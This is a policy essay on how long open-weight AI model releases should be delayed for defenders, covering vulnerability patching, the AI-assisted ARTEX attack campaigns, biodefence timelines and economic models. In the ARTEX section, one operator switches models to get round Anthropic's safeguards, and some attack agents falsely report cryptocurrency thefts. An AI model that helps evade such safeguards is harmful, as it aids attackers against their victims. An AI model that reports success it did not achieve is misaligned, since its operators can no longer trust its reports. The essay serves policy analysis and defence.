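An earlier search of Firefox by Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 in expert time. If checking cost $25,000 and running the model cost $10,000, each real flaw would cost about $1,590 to find and confirm. If the model were free, the figure would fall only to about $1,140. Neither figure includes the cost of repairing the flaw.

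A maintainer who receives a plausible vulnerability report may have to work through unfamiliar code, test several versions, check that the patch breaks nothing else and coordinate the release. Rejecting a false report can take as long as confirming a real one. Companies can pay staff to do this work, but many open-source maintainers do it unpaid at night and on weekends.

Firefox shows what a well-staffed project can do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high in severity. In April, it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. Mozilla already had systems for testing code automatically, removing duplicate reports and checking patches, and it connected the model to them. Some of the flaws would have let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. According to Mozilla's *Behind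 the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), older automated methods are notoriously bad at finding such flaws.

Defenders also patch faster when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Paying for maintainers' time may therefore be a cheap way to get more protection from each month of delay, since better models for finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

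Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* takes an optimistic view of the long run. It argues that attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to find them all. That advantage shrinks if finding every flaw becomes easy. This is plausible for Firefox, but it depends on defenders repairing flaws about as fast as models find them.

### The patch gap

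Publishing a fix for a software flaw can put users at risk until they install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was. The period between a fix becoming public and users installing it is called the *patch gap*.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Because Firefox is open source, anyone could see the fixes in its code a median of 19 days before Mozilla shipped them. Mozilla has since begun releasing its smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. On Windows, Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organisation's computers, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

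Such waits used to be fairly safe. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. But Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit from a Firefox fix in under an hour, and had working exploits for eight of the 18 fixes in about 12 hours. Those tests attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, so a criminal would have needed to do more work to carry out a real attack. Real attacks have also become faster. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo, another open-source tool, in under ten hours.

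Open-weight models can also turn patches into exploits. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could build exploits from unshipped Firefox fixes for about $1,000 each. Mozilla can respond by shipping fixes faster or by keeping more of them private until release day. Neither helps the owner of a hospital scanner or a factory controller, who may have to wait for scheduled maintenance or the manufacturer's permission to update. Every patch that Glasswing produces for such a device's software also helps attackers locate the flaw.

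A longer lag therefore helps defenders most before they publish a fix. After that, they have hours or days to act, even if the model's release is still months away.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had broken into systems or taken services offline. On 5 December the FBI warned that it had seen AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times reported in *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* that officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of several recent break-ins at US agencies, but the agencies have not confirmed this and China denies it.

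Many of the attackers used ARTEX, a free program published in July for testing an organisation's own security. ARTEX connects to a separate AI model, gives it hacking tools and divides an attack into tasks for several AI agents. One China-linked group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in under two weeks, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of them. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that another group went from choosing a target to having privileged access in less than three hours.

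#### What open weights contributed

Open-weight models played a part. The NCSC said attackers combined such tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had accidentally exposed their databases. Chinese models were the most common, usually from DeepSeek's Flash family, and three installations had American models. One operator switched to more permissive Chinese models when safeguards interrupted their use of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026).

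The models were also cheap. One operator ran agents for about two weeks against ten services that sign iPhone apps, using models that Check Point estimates cost $700 to $1,500. The operator stole more than 300 signing certificates, but only three passed every check. Another operator gave agents 292 goals aimed at stealing cryptocurrency and earned nothing. Some of those agents reported successful thefts even though the wallet was empty.

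It's much harder to say how many of these attacks depended on downloadable weights. Attackers can also use DeepSeek's models through the company's paid service, where the company could in principle monitor and ban them. Check Point based its estimate on that service's prices, which doesn't show whether the operator used the service or ran a downloaded copy. Closed models helped attackers too. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that whoever attacked South Korean financial institutions in September and October had used ARTEX with Claude.

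The timing is also ambiguous, because GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, just before the increase, but ARTEX had appeared only a month or two earlier. Check Point and CrowdStrike both name DeepSeek's models as the main ones used in the attacks they examined, so withholding GLM-5.3 for longer would probably have made little difference to those attacks.

The attackers mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said these resulted from years of neglect, such as weak passwords and systems left exposed to the internet, and were not new memory bugs of the kind Mythos Preview finds or known but unpatched flaws. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers usually choose the easiest reliable way in, and an automated password guesser is easier to use than a browser exploit. The autumn attacks are therefore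 little evidence of whether Glasswing's repairs worked. The repairs may have stopped more sophisticated attacks, or few attackers may have needed to attempt any.

A lack of warning was not the main problem either. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that most hacking groups below the top tier would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Organisations could have strengthened their passwords and taken old systems offline at any time since. Doing so now should still help, because ARTEX by default sends rapid bursts of requests that stand out in network logs, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

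### Biological defences take longer

The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured applies to hacking. The lag in biology may be shorter, since gpt-oss-120b nearly tied with OpenAI's best closed model. To defend against biological attack, governments can stockpile masks before anyone has a dangerous model, but scientists can't design a vaccine against an unknown virus until they have its genetic sequence.

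**DNA synthesis screening** is a form of avoidance. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A company that already screens might update its software in weeks or months. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that screening programs had missed AI-redesigned versions of toxins, and that updated programs caught most but not all of them.

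Requiring every company to screen takes much longer. In April 2024 the US government published a framework that gave federally funded laboratories about a year before they had to buy only from companies that screen. Days after the starting date, a new executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework. Even a firm US rule would not cover suppliers in other countries.

**Protective equipment** works against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones. How quickly manufacturers can supply it depends on whether they have idle machines. In March 2020, 3M said it had doubled its N95 respirator output since January, to over 1.1 billion a year, but expected that nearly doubling it again would take up to 12 more months. A six-month buffer would therefore be enough to buy a useful stockpile, particularly of reusable respirators, but probably not to build many new factories.

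**Disease surveillance** shortens the time before anyone notices an attack. The US set up a national wastewater testing system in September 2020, and it took roughly three years to cover more than 100 million people. It mainly tests for known diseases. To detect an engineered virus, a network would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and pick out anything unusual, which costs more and gives results that are harder to interpret.

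**Vaccines and drugs** take even longer. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days and injected its first trial volunteer in March, but no Western regulator authorised a COVID-19 vaccine until December, almost 11 months after the sequence was published. Vaccinating half the world took about another year. Pfizer's antiviral drug Paxlovid took about 17 months to go from the first synthesis of its active ingredient to US authorisation, even though the company could build on earlier work against a related virus.

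#### Is attack really so much faster?

The COVID-19 dates support Dario Amodei's argument that a biological attack could move far faster than a vaccine. Since 2021 the G7 countries have backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But an outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would reach around 1.6 million cases after 14 weeks, or about 100 days. AI may not speed up vaccines much, because designing the COVID-19 vaccine took only days. The rest of the time went on trials and manufacturing, which better models would shorten less.

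The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts the defenders' time only from the outbreak and leaves out the time an attacker needs to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, spent years and a great deal of money on biological weapons in the 1990s and never managed a mass-casualty attack with them. A capable model might remove some of the obstacles the cult faced, but an attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it. Screening and police work might stop the attack during that time.

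Other defences can also slow an outbreak while a vaccine is being developed. If respirators and better ventilation slowed the same outbreak so that cases doubled every two weeks, there would be about 12,800 cases after 14 weeks instead of 1.6 million. Governments can put these defences in place without knowing which virus is coming. They can also use the months before a model is released to prepare for a faster vaccine, by reserving factory capacity and agreeing on trial procedures. For a known threat, they can even make the vaccine ahead of time, as the US has done by stockpiling smallpox vaccine.

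Amodei's claim is therefore strongest against a plan that relies on inventing a cure after an attack. It is weaker against defences already in place, but most countries would need years to build those, which is longer than one lag.

In the table, "4 to 7 months" is the lag measured for hacking, and defenders have that long only if they receive a warning on the first day. The biology rows also use the hacking figure, and the times needed for slow devices and screening software are rough estimates.

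| Defence | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing serious flaws in a well-staffed program | Weeks | 4 to 7 months |
| Repairing flaws in volunteer-run software | Two weeks to many months | 4 to 7 months |
| Shipping a Firefox fix that is already visible in public code | 19 days (median in early 2026), probably less now | Hours to days |
| Installing a released fix on managed office computers | 7 to 11 days | Hours to days |
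| Installing a released fix on industrial or medical devices | Months, sometimes years | Hours to days |
| Updating DNA screening software | Weeks to months | 4 to 7 months, perhaps less |
| Requiring DNA companies to screen | More than a year | 4 to 7 months, perhaps less |
| Doubling respirator production | About 2 months with idle machines, up to a year without | 4 to 7 months, perhaps less |
| Building a national wastewater testing network | About 3 years | 4 to 7 months, perhaps less |
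| Developing a vaccine for a new virus | 11 months in 2020; the goal is 100 days | None before the outbreak |
| Developing a new antiviral drug | About 17 months for Paxlovid | None before the outbreak, unless a related virus is known |

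## Calculating when a delay is worth its cost

Defenders would often like developers to wait until defensive work is finished, but every month of waiting has drawbacks, and a competitor may publish first. Economists studied a similar trade-off for software flaws long before anyone applied it to AI models.

### How long to keep a software flaw secret

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long a vendor should have to repair a flaw before the public hears of it. A social planner, such as a public coordination centre, sets a period during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. With immediate disclosure, attackers learn of the flaw before users have a patch. But a vendor whose flaw stays secret indefinitely has little reason to hurry, because its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack.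 The best deadline therefore lies between immediate disclosure and indefinite secrecy.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for secrecy to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before someone else finds it, and users must be able to install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI weakens all three. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) found that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws, since secrecy then hides little from them. Withholding a model likewise achieves less when attackers can easily get another one.

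### Giving defenders a head start

Landolt and colleagues apply this reasoning to the release of a model. A laboratory chooses how many weeks to give defenders exclusive access. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch.

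Each side gets one attempt a week, and its chance of success depends on its model. A step with a 25 percent chance takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring attacks that start from the patch, gives these averages:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
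| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up the attacker more than the defender, so the defender gains an advantage only by having exclusive access to it for a while.

For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is 24 weeks (168 days) when the two sides compete over two flaws, and 12 weeks when there is only one. These figures are imprecise because the weekly chances are estimates from GPT-5.1 role-playing five security experts, and the researchers chose the cost of waiting from a range in which a limited wait comes out best. The calculation also leaves out competition between laboratories. The weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, came out 143 days after the Mythos announcement, so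 a competitor would have ended a 168-day head start 25 days early.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes substitution in the calculation. A laboratory already has a model that people could use for attack or defence, and three groups want it. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software, and they often lack the sophisticated attackers' alternatives. A social planner compares four policies:

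- keeping the model behind a controlled service
- giving it to selected defenders first and publishing the weights later
- publishing at once with default safeguards
- publishing at once with almost no safeguards

The planner judges each policy by its total welfare, *W*:

*W* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) [benefits(*t*) − harm(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts later years, and *I* is a one-off term for losses that arise because nobody can recall published weights. Harm grows with the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do. It also includes opportunistic misuse, which is highest when anyone can download the model without safeguards.

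If the laboratory withholds the model, each group may still find an adequate substitute. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year has one after *t* years with probability 1 − e^(−*λt*). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after a year an attacker has a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Publishing the model at once would give both groups certain access, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. Withholding it therefore reduces defenders' access more than attackers'.

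That isn't enough to justify publishing, because an opportunistic attacker with no other route gains the full 100 points. If defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers do, publishing also helps those attackers more than it helps defenders.

#### When publishing becomes better than control

In a simplified version, where harm is proportional to capability, there can be a tipping point. Suppose sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, and let *θ* be the yearly net loss from publishing in that case, divided by the yearly harm those attackers could do with the model. Publishing is better than keeping control when the attackers' rate of finding substitutes is above

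*ρθ* / (1 − *θ*)

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and a *θ* of 0.75, the tipping point is a substitution rate of 1.05 per year, so control is better than publishing only if attackers need more than about 11 months on average to find a substitute. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are so severe that *θ* is 1 or more, control is better however fast attackers find substitutes. If *θ* is zero or less, publishing is always better.

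#### When a head start protects anyone

Selected defenders benefit from a head start only if they have working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders complete protection at a rate of *μ* per year and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The table uses Commey's value for *μ*, 2.5 per year, which means defenders need 4.8 months on average. The middle column uses Commey's rate for attackers. The last column is based on attackers needing only five months, which is within the lag AISI measured for hacking. Commey warns that the lag between releases differs from the time an attacker needs, so the last column is only an illustration.

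| Length of head start | Attackers need 12.6 months on average | Attackers need 5 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 9% |
| 90 days | 42% | 36% |
| 6 months | 60% | 47% |
| 1 year | 70% | 51% |
| No limit | 72% | 51% |

When attackers find substitutes quickly, a longer head start soon stops helping. If defenders worked twice as fast, the 90-day figure in the last column would rise from 36 to 57 percent, more than an unlimited head start achieves at the original speed. Funding patching may therefore help more than delaying release.

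#### What the simulations found

Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards was the best policy in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, control in 18 percent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These percentages depend on which inputs Commey allowed, so they are not probabilities. Control was best in 32 percent of cases with wider input ranges and in 8 percent with narrower ones.

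The level of opportunistic misuse had a larger effect on how often control was the best policy than the speed of substitution did. Control was best in 25 percent of cases when attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 13 percent when they were fastest. It was best in 2.5 percent of cases when opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38 percent when misuse was highest.

Two of Commey's assumptions are questionable. In the main example, default safeguards prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, which seems high when anyone can download copies with the refusals already removed. The discount rate also makes a harm count 30 percent less if it comes a year later, so a delay looks useful even if defenders don't use the extra time. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers need to find an adequate substitute and how long defenders take to turn access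 into protection.

### Can a compulsory wait backfire?

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that a compulsory wait would make models less safe. Qi considers two firms developing models that become better and safer the longer the firms work on them. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, so both release too early. A regulator requires a fixed wait between announcing a model and releasing it, and development has to stop at the announcement. Qi concludes that the firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait and release less finished models on the same dates as before. In Qi's numerical example, welfare falls from −0.587 to −1.144.

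Qi acknowledges that the result depends on development stopping, but it doesn't follow even if development stops. Suppose the wait lasts Δ years and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. The wait multiplies the profits from going first and going second by the same factor, e^(−*r*Δ), which cancels out when a firm compares them. Both firms announce when they would otherwise have released, and the same models come out Δ years later. Welfare in Qi's example would then improve slightly, to −0.576, because the harm comes later.

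If firms may keep developing during the wait, they have a reason to announce early. Qi expects the wait to postpone release in this case, but a firm can start the waiting period before its model is finished and still release it on the original date. Defenders would get notice but no extra time, and evaluators would test an unfinished model. A compulsory wait therefore works better if the developer has to submit the exact weights it will publish.

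Qi also assumes that a better AI model does less harm. That may be true of accidents, but a model that is better at hacking is more dangerous if attackers use it. If firms did rush, their open-weight models might be less reliable but also less useful to attackers.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows how the main quantities interact. It does not come from any of these papers, and its numbers are invented.

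- *H* is the harm that attackers would do with the model if nobody had prepared.
- *T* describes how slowly defences improve. After *t* months of work, a share e^(−*t*/*T*) of the original exposure remains, so after *T* months 37 percent is left.
- *B* is the number of months defenders have already used.
- *b* is the benefit of open access per month, in the same units as *H*.
- *s* is the share of the harm that would come anyway through substitution.

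Suppose the developer waits another *x* months. Its decision affects only (1 − *s*)*H* of the harm, and defenders will have had *B* + *x* months to reduce it. The cost to minimise is the remaining harm plus the lost benefit:

(1 − *s*)*H* e^(−(*B* + *x*)/*T*) + *bx*

Waiting is worthwhile as long as each further month prevents more than *b* of harm. At the best stopping point the two are equal:

((1 − *s*)*H* / *T*) e^(−(*B* + *x*)/*T*) = *b*

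Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *T* ln((1 − *s*)*H* / (*bT*)) − *B*

If the answer is negative, the developer should not wait at all.

With *H* = 100, *T* = 6, *B* = 5, *b* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, the term inside the logarithm is 50/12, or about 4.17. Its logarithm is 1.43, and multiplying that by 6 gives 8.6 months of total preparation. Defenders have already had five months, so the best extra delay is about 3.6 months. The table shows why waiting stops being worthwhile soon after that.

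| Extra month | Harm prevented | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.3 | 2 |
| Second | 2.8 | 2 |
| Third | 2.4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 2 |
| Fifth | 1.7 | 2 |

The gain is modest. The best delay prevents 9.7 units of harm and costs 7.1 units of benefit, a net gain of 2.6.

If *s* is 0.9, the best delay is zero, because the developer's decision affects only 10 of the 100 units of harm and even the first month of delay prevents less than the 2 units it costs. With the other numbers unchanged, no delay is worthwhile once *s* passes about 0.72.

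Now let *H* be 10,000 and *T* be 36, which might suit a biological threat with slow defences, and return *s* to 0.5. The best extra delay is about 148 months, or 12 years, which is close to prevention. By then defenders would have removed almost 99 percent of the exposure. But the formula assumes that *s* stays at 0.5 for all 12 years, although training an equivalent model gets cheaper every year.

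Slow defences justify a long wait only if the stakes are also high. With *H* at 100, *s* at 0.5 and *T* at 24, for example, the best delay is zero, because each month of waiting achieves too little.

#### What the formula leaves out

The formula lets substitution reduce the harm a delay can prevent, but not the benefit it postpones. That is right if attackers steal a model, because hospitals gain nothing from the theft. But if another developer publishes an equivalent model, hospitals can use it too. When substitutes supply the same share of the harm and the benefit, *s* cancels out and the best delay is 7.7 months. This holds even at *s* = 0.9, where the formula gives zero, although the developer's decision matters much less at that level of substitution. Substitution therefore weakens the case for delay most when attackers have access to substitutes that honest users lack. In practice,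 the developer could plan to wait, but publish early if a competitor releases an equivalent model.

Exposure may also fall less smoothly than e^(−*t*/*T*). *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations in which AI finds flaws faster than staff can repair them. Overloaded staff get worse at deciding what to fix first, and the backlog leaves systems more exposed. A longer delay could then help little unless the organisations also hired more staff.

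*T* is hard to estimate even for software. *SoK* (2026) reports that Chrome took medians of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026. The median was 148 days for the latest flaws handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports to many vendors. If repairs followed the formula's curve, *T* would be about two months for Chrome and seven months for flaws handled by the Zero Day Initiative, not counting the time users take to install the fixes.

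People also learn about a model's harms by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* finds that if regulators discover harms only through use, faster adoption is generally better, especially when it can be reversed. Published weights can't be recalled, so this argument supports hosted access more than publication. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about risks over time, and find that gradual adoption is best.

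Finally, *H* is a guess about attacks that may never happen. Doubling it adds about four months to the best delay when *T* is 6, but 25 months when *T* is 36. People who disagree about the size of the danger are therefore more likely to agree on a delay for software than on one for biology.

### How to judge a real delay

A delay gains time only if the developer would otherwise have published its weights sooner, and only until a competitor publishes an equivalent model. Suppose a developer planned to publish on 1 March and waited until 1 July, but a competitor published an equivalent on 15 April. The delay gained about six weeks, even though the developer held its weights back for four months. To let others check the time gained, developers could record their planned release date with an outside body before they decide on a delay.

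The usable buffer is the amount of notice defenders get. Evaluators should report it separately for groups such as hospitals and volunteer maintainers, because an average would not show which groups heard late.

To check whether defenders used the delay to reduce exposure, evaluators can count how many serious weaknesses defenders had repaired by release day and how many users had installed the repairs. They also need a comparison group, because defenders would have fixed some weaknesses without the delay.

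Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares the large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. It subtracts the change among the Chinese firms from the change among the US firms to remove trends that affected both. By this measure, early access more than doubled the number of flaws that firms disclosed, and the firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

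The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the programme, but the number exploited did not change. If firms disclose more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by more than half without any attack being prevented. The result eases the concern that disclosing more flaws is dangerous, but it is weak evidence that early access reduced attacks. Mosk also could not observe whether users had installed the patches.

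A warning that names a test and a range of dates is a false alarm if no model passes the test by the end of that range. Evaluators should also count dangerous models that arrived without a warning. If a developer holds back a model that passes, the successful delay could look like a failed forecast, so it is fairer to judge the forecast by when the model was finished rather than when it was released.

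The last measure is the benefit that a delay postpones, which depends on what people could use in the meantime. For example, Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 had little effect on customers of its paid service and mainly affected people who needed to run the model on their own machines. Evaluators could ask these users what they did instead and whether another open-weight model would have been good enough.

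## The case for prevention and the case against it

In the worked example, the best delay for a biological threat was 12 years. If a developer should hold a model back for that long, a government might reasonably ask why the developer should ever release the weights. Some people want to keep a few capabilities out of public hands permanently. Their critics think that nobody could enforce this for long, and that the attempt would cost money, restrict freedom and deprive people of useful technology.

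### Nonproliferation

The best-known case for prevention is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit its spread if it favours attackers and the damage could be catastrophic. They call the matter debatable if the technology favours attackers but does only local damage.

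Hendrycks and colleagues put AI that can design biological weapons or attack infrastructure in this last group. A virus multiplies while scientists are still looking for a cure. Power and water companies often leave software unpatched for years because they can't switch the system off or the supplier has gone out of business. To keep such AI from terrorists, they propose tracking advanced chips, guarding closed weights and putting safeguards on hosted models. They also suggest an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think publication could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are more likely than states to make biological weapons.

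A recent case supports part of this argument. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News points out that Anthropic could find this use partly because it runs the model itself.

Toner wrote her essay partly in reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees that terrorists will try to use AI and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. Her objection is about enforcement. In her analogy, if building a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year, inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants but end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She expects the same with a fixed-capability target in AI, because controls would have to reach more people as training gets cheaper and would still work less well.

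The two sides are closer than this contrast suggests. Toner describes Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent access indefinitely, but they also say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This resembles Toner's adaptation buffer. She supports limited restrictions, and she says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. The two sides still disagree about which work should come first, and the proposed agreement on virologist models has no end date.

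Toner concedes that her approach may fail if progress is very fast and several new threats arrive at once. This is a serious concession, since between April and December 2026 defenders had to deal with models that build exploits, intrusions run by AI agents and weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But it does little to support the case for prevention, because fast progress also shortens how long any control works.

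Critics also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that a few countries can withhold. It adds that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The point about uranium is strong, but the point about gradual value applies better to states than to terrorists. A model that can guide a novice through every step of making a virus may be far more dangerous than one that can help with all but the last step.

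### Resilience instead of extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worry about what governments would have to do to make prevention work. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they consider a measure more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June arguably did all three, whereas a law against publishing virologist models would at least go through Congress.

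Critics of prevention expect the government's powers to grow. In their view, a government that limited chip exports would then restrict open weights, because people could still download capable models. It would next restrict access to hosted models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. The critics ask supporters of prevention to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues partly do, since they draw a line at expert virology and would rather make developers liable for misuse than license them.

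Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that programs that search for software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and have mostly helped defenders. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later relented, and encryption made online banking possible. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds knocking major websites offline. These precedents come from software, though, which people can repair in weeks. For biology, they would rely on the steps an attacker still has to take after consulting a model, such as ordering DNA. Screening those orders helps whether or not AI was involved.

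Their best argument is that if a country relies on controlling access, a single discovery that makes training cheaper could undo its whole policy. The damage would be greater if the country had neglected everything else in the meantime.

But they also admit that resilience needs many agencies, companies and local governments to work together, and that the US government is bad at this. If the government won't do this work, resilience is not much of an alternative. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) blames restriction for some of the neglect, arguing that it takes up money and attention that could go to patching. But the paper's own example suggests another cause, since the Trump administration, which proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget, has mostly wanted fewer rules for AI.

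Prevention also has drawbacks for people in countries without AI cloud computing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with AI chips. Elsewhere, people can send their data abroad or download a model small enough to run on the computers they have. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting downloads without offering a supervised alternative would push many users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers.

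### What happens when a model fails a test

Dario Amodei's position looks like a compromise. In his July post for Anthropic, he opposed banning open-weight models as a category but called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global, so China would have to agree, and he hopes that a shared fear of biological weapons would persuade it to.

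Amodei does not say what should happen when an open-weight model fails a mandatory test. The developer of a closed model could add filters or limit access to vetted users, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to remove the dangerous capability, wait until defenders were ready, or never publish the weights. If the developer couldn't remove the capability and nobody set a limit on the wait, mandatory testing would amount to prevention for that model.

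MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to test for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. For an open-weight model, the NSA could presumably recommend anything from filtering to not publishing at all.

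The baseline used in the tests also matters. OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this baseline a moving target, noting that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without comparable evaluations. If testers measure only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of existing models, one careless release lowers the standard for everyone. But under a fixed standard, a careful developer may have to withhold a model even when people can already download its equal, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

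Some American proposals would restrict the use of open-weight models instead of their publication. In November two House committee chairmen urged the government to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. That might protect agencies from flaws in the models, but it would not stop criminals because, as Amodei says of similar proposals, they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

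### The industry letter and the Hugging Face attack

Microsoft published an open letter on 24 July, while the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese models. The signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They also warn against relying on a few closed models, because a failure or break-in at one would hurt everyone who depends on it, and outsiders might not be able to tell that it had happened. They want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions.

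The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the signatories have a business interest in open models, and some sell access to them. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, which signed, was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accuse it of exaggerating the risks to protect itself from cheaper competitors. Because both sides have financial interests, their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

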